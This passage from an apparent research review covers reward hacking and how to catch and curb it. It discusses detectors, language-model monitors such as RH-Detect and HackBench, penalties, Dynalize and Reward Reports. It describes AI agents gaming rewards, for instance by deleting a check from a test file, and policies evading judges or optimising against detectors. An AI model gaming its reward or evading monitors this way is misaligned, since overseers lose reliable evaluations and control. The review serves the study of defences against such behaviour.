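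The detectors measure how much a policy's action choices differ from the trusted policy's at each step. Two average this difference over a run, using different formulas, and a third uses its range. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Environment and flaw | Problematic policies | Average (Jensen-Shannon) | Average (Hellinger) | Range (Hellinger) |
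|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed counts only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed replaces commuting time | 7 of 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent in at least one environment, and the best detector differed between environments. A team would need the true reward to find out which one to use. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. They used whichever threshold gave the best score, yet 5 of the 15 scores equal what a detector would get by flagging every policy.

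Detectors that compare a system's policy with a trusted one flag differences between the two, and a real improvement may differ from the trusted policy as much as an exploit does. This is a serious weakness when the system learns in operation, because its policy is supposed to change. Pan and colleagues also warn that if developers put a detector into the training objective, the policy will optimise against it.

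### How detection studies make their gaming cases

Language models can read a record of what an agent did and judge whether it gamed its task. In October 2026, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six models this way on 5,021 examples, about half of which contained gaming. The best model had an AUROC of 96 percent. The examples came from six public datasets, and most of the gaming was staged:

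| Dataset | Examples | Did researchers elicit the gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Yes |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | Yes |
| TRACE | 517 | Yes |
| MALT | 419 | In some cases |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | No |
| Matonski | 100 | Yes |

About 85 percent of the examples therefore came from datasets whose makers had deliberately elicited gaming. TRACE's own paper, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), classes it as a synthetically generated benchmark. The one dataset with only spontaneous gaming was easy to judge because the gaming consisted of deleting a check from a test file. Four of the models judged 98 to 100 percent of its examples correctly.

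The same four models did worse on MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs of tool use like Composer's. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of gaming they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the cause.

Gaming is also much rarer in live use than in a test set. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 2.2 percent of honest examples, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 89 percent of the gaming. If 1 in 1,000 live sessions involved gaming, the model would flag about 89 real cases and 2,200 honest ones in every 100,000 sessions. Reviewers would find one real case for every 26 flags. The total number of flags could still be useful as a warning, because it would rise from about 2,300 to 6,500 if the exploit spread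 to 5 percent of sessions.

Li and colleagues found it hard to collect natural examples of gaming because their agents rarely gamed research tasks when the instructions forbade it. The examples they did find covered only a few types. Their benchmark, HackBench, therefore combines 41 runs containing natural gaming with 128 honest runs into which a language model inserted gaming commands. The median run has 264 commands, and typically one is part of the exploit. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65 out of 100 for identifying the gaming commands. Every run contains gaming, so this score doesn't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. A language model screened the runs for natural gaming before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any exploit the model missed.

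*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors of reward hacking in control agents. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78 percent of the flags were correct, and the detectors caught 82 percent of the reward hacking. Three of the 15 environments were built to provoke it. The two detectors that contributed most compare the proxy with the true objective, which a live system can't observe. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in production, where conditions change, false alarms have serious consequences and agents may learn to evade the detectors.

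### Rollback

A team that has kept old versions of its system can roll back quickly, but it can't rely on the reward to choose which version to restore. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model that predicts psychologists' preferences. The chatbot's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark with a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. Restoring the best version would have reversed the decline, but only the benchmark scores showed which version that was.

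Restoring an earlier policy doesn't undo the later policy's effects on users. For example, people who had followed new accounts they found through X's algorithm kept following them after switching it off. And if the reward stays the same, a learner that resumes training may well find the exploit again.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers can also build a safeguard into training by making the learner maximise

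proxy return − λ × distance from a trusted policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Too strong a penalty keeps the learner from improving, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that too weak a penalty lets it exploit the reward again. Sometimes no strength works. Take these made-up policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | Distance |
|---|---|---|
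| Trusted | 10 | 0 |
| Real improvement | 12 | 4 |
| Exploit | 20 | 5 |

The improvement beats the trusted policy only if λ is below 0.5 and beats the exploit only if λ is above 8, so no λ works. If the exploit's distance were 30 instead of 5, any λ between about 0.31 and 0.5 would work. The penalty therefore helps when exploits are much farther from the trusted policy than improvements are.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable λ in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each and several versions of the penalty. In one grid world, 40 to 100 percent of runs had a suitable λ, depending on the version. In another, none did. The paper proposes a competing method, and grid worlds are far simpler than live systems, but the conflict it describes could arise in live systems too.

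A penalty can limit how much a system improves, as Laidlaw and colleagues found in simulations. In their traffic and glucose simulations, training with the best penalty produced about 85 percent as much improvement over the base policy as training on the true reward. In the COVID simulation, it produced only 21 percent as much, perhaps because good behaviour there is very different from the base policy's. The penalty on individual actions that developers commonly use for language models produced almost no improvement in that simulation.

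Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that this common penalty restricts language models too much because it applies to each word fragment. They instead penalise answers that look unusual inside the reward model compared with answers from before reinforcement learning. They also use the share of these outliers as a signal to stop training. In their experiments, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as gamed stood out clearly, but any exploits that GPT-4 overlooked would not have been counted. A polite goodbye from Meta's chatbot might not look unusual by this measure.

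### Dynalize: penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, adds penalties for exploits as they appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that training is about to reinforce.
2. It can add one penalty to a list, worded so that a judge can check it on a single answer.
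3. A smaller model checks every answer against the list. Each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the reward.
4. The system drops a penalty when no answer triggers it any more.

The researchers tried this on counselling and short-story writing, training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

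| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize ended with a lower score from the reward model but better results on both benchmarks. Without it, about 60 percent of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The language model was instructed to look for some typical tricks, such as formulaic openings and asking several questions at once. The model wrote 20 penalties for counselling, some for these tricks and others for habits more specific to counselling, such as unrequested lectures on psychology.

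The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The model that wrote the penalties, GLM 5.2, also scored both benchmarks. When two other models rescored the counselling conversations, the gains were at least as large, but those are language models too. About half of the counselling gain came from one of the five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. Some penalties may also reflect GLM 5.2's biases more than patients' needs, since its output alone determined what counted as a flaw.

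The policy can avoid a penalty by dropping the bad behaviour or by changing it until the judge no longer recognises it. The researchers didn't test directly for this kind of evasion, but two of their results show why it matters. In the story task, the system dropped a penalty for excessive length and later had to bring it back. The researchers also retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the exploits they had found, but the new model was just as easy to game, mostly through different exploits. A team using Dynalize on a live product would therefore still need a benchmark that neither the policy nor the penalty writer trains on.

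The method would probably miss rare exploits as well. The system keeps a new penalty only if the language model finds the habit in answers to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. If an exploit appeared with one prompt in 1,000, the chance that any sample during the 200 steps would include two such prompts would be about 0.5 percent. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent an exploit before it appears in the model's answers.

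### Reward Reports

Safeguards also depend on people knowing what the system is optimising, which keeps changing while a deployed system learns. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that developers keep a running record of it, called a Reward Report. The report lists the feedback the system uses and the measures its designers considered, and gives their reasons for choosing the states, actions and rewards. It also states when developers must revise it, for instance after evaluating the system's performance or when the system's surroundings change.

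Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders such as trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to be able to audit these choices and challenge them in court. They also recommend the reports as part of continuous oversight in safety-critical areas. They argue that reinforcement learning needs this scrutiny because many of its risks come from how designers specify the task, so checking a finished model's outputs is not enough.

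A report for Composer could have included the rule that dropped examples with invalid tool calls, and a reader might then have asked what happened to the users in those sessions. The report could also have named someone to check the share of invalid calls and specified the level at which training had to stop, though it would not have predicted the exploit.
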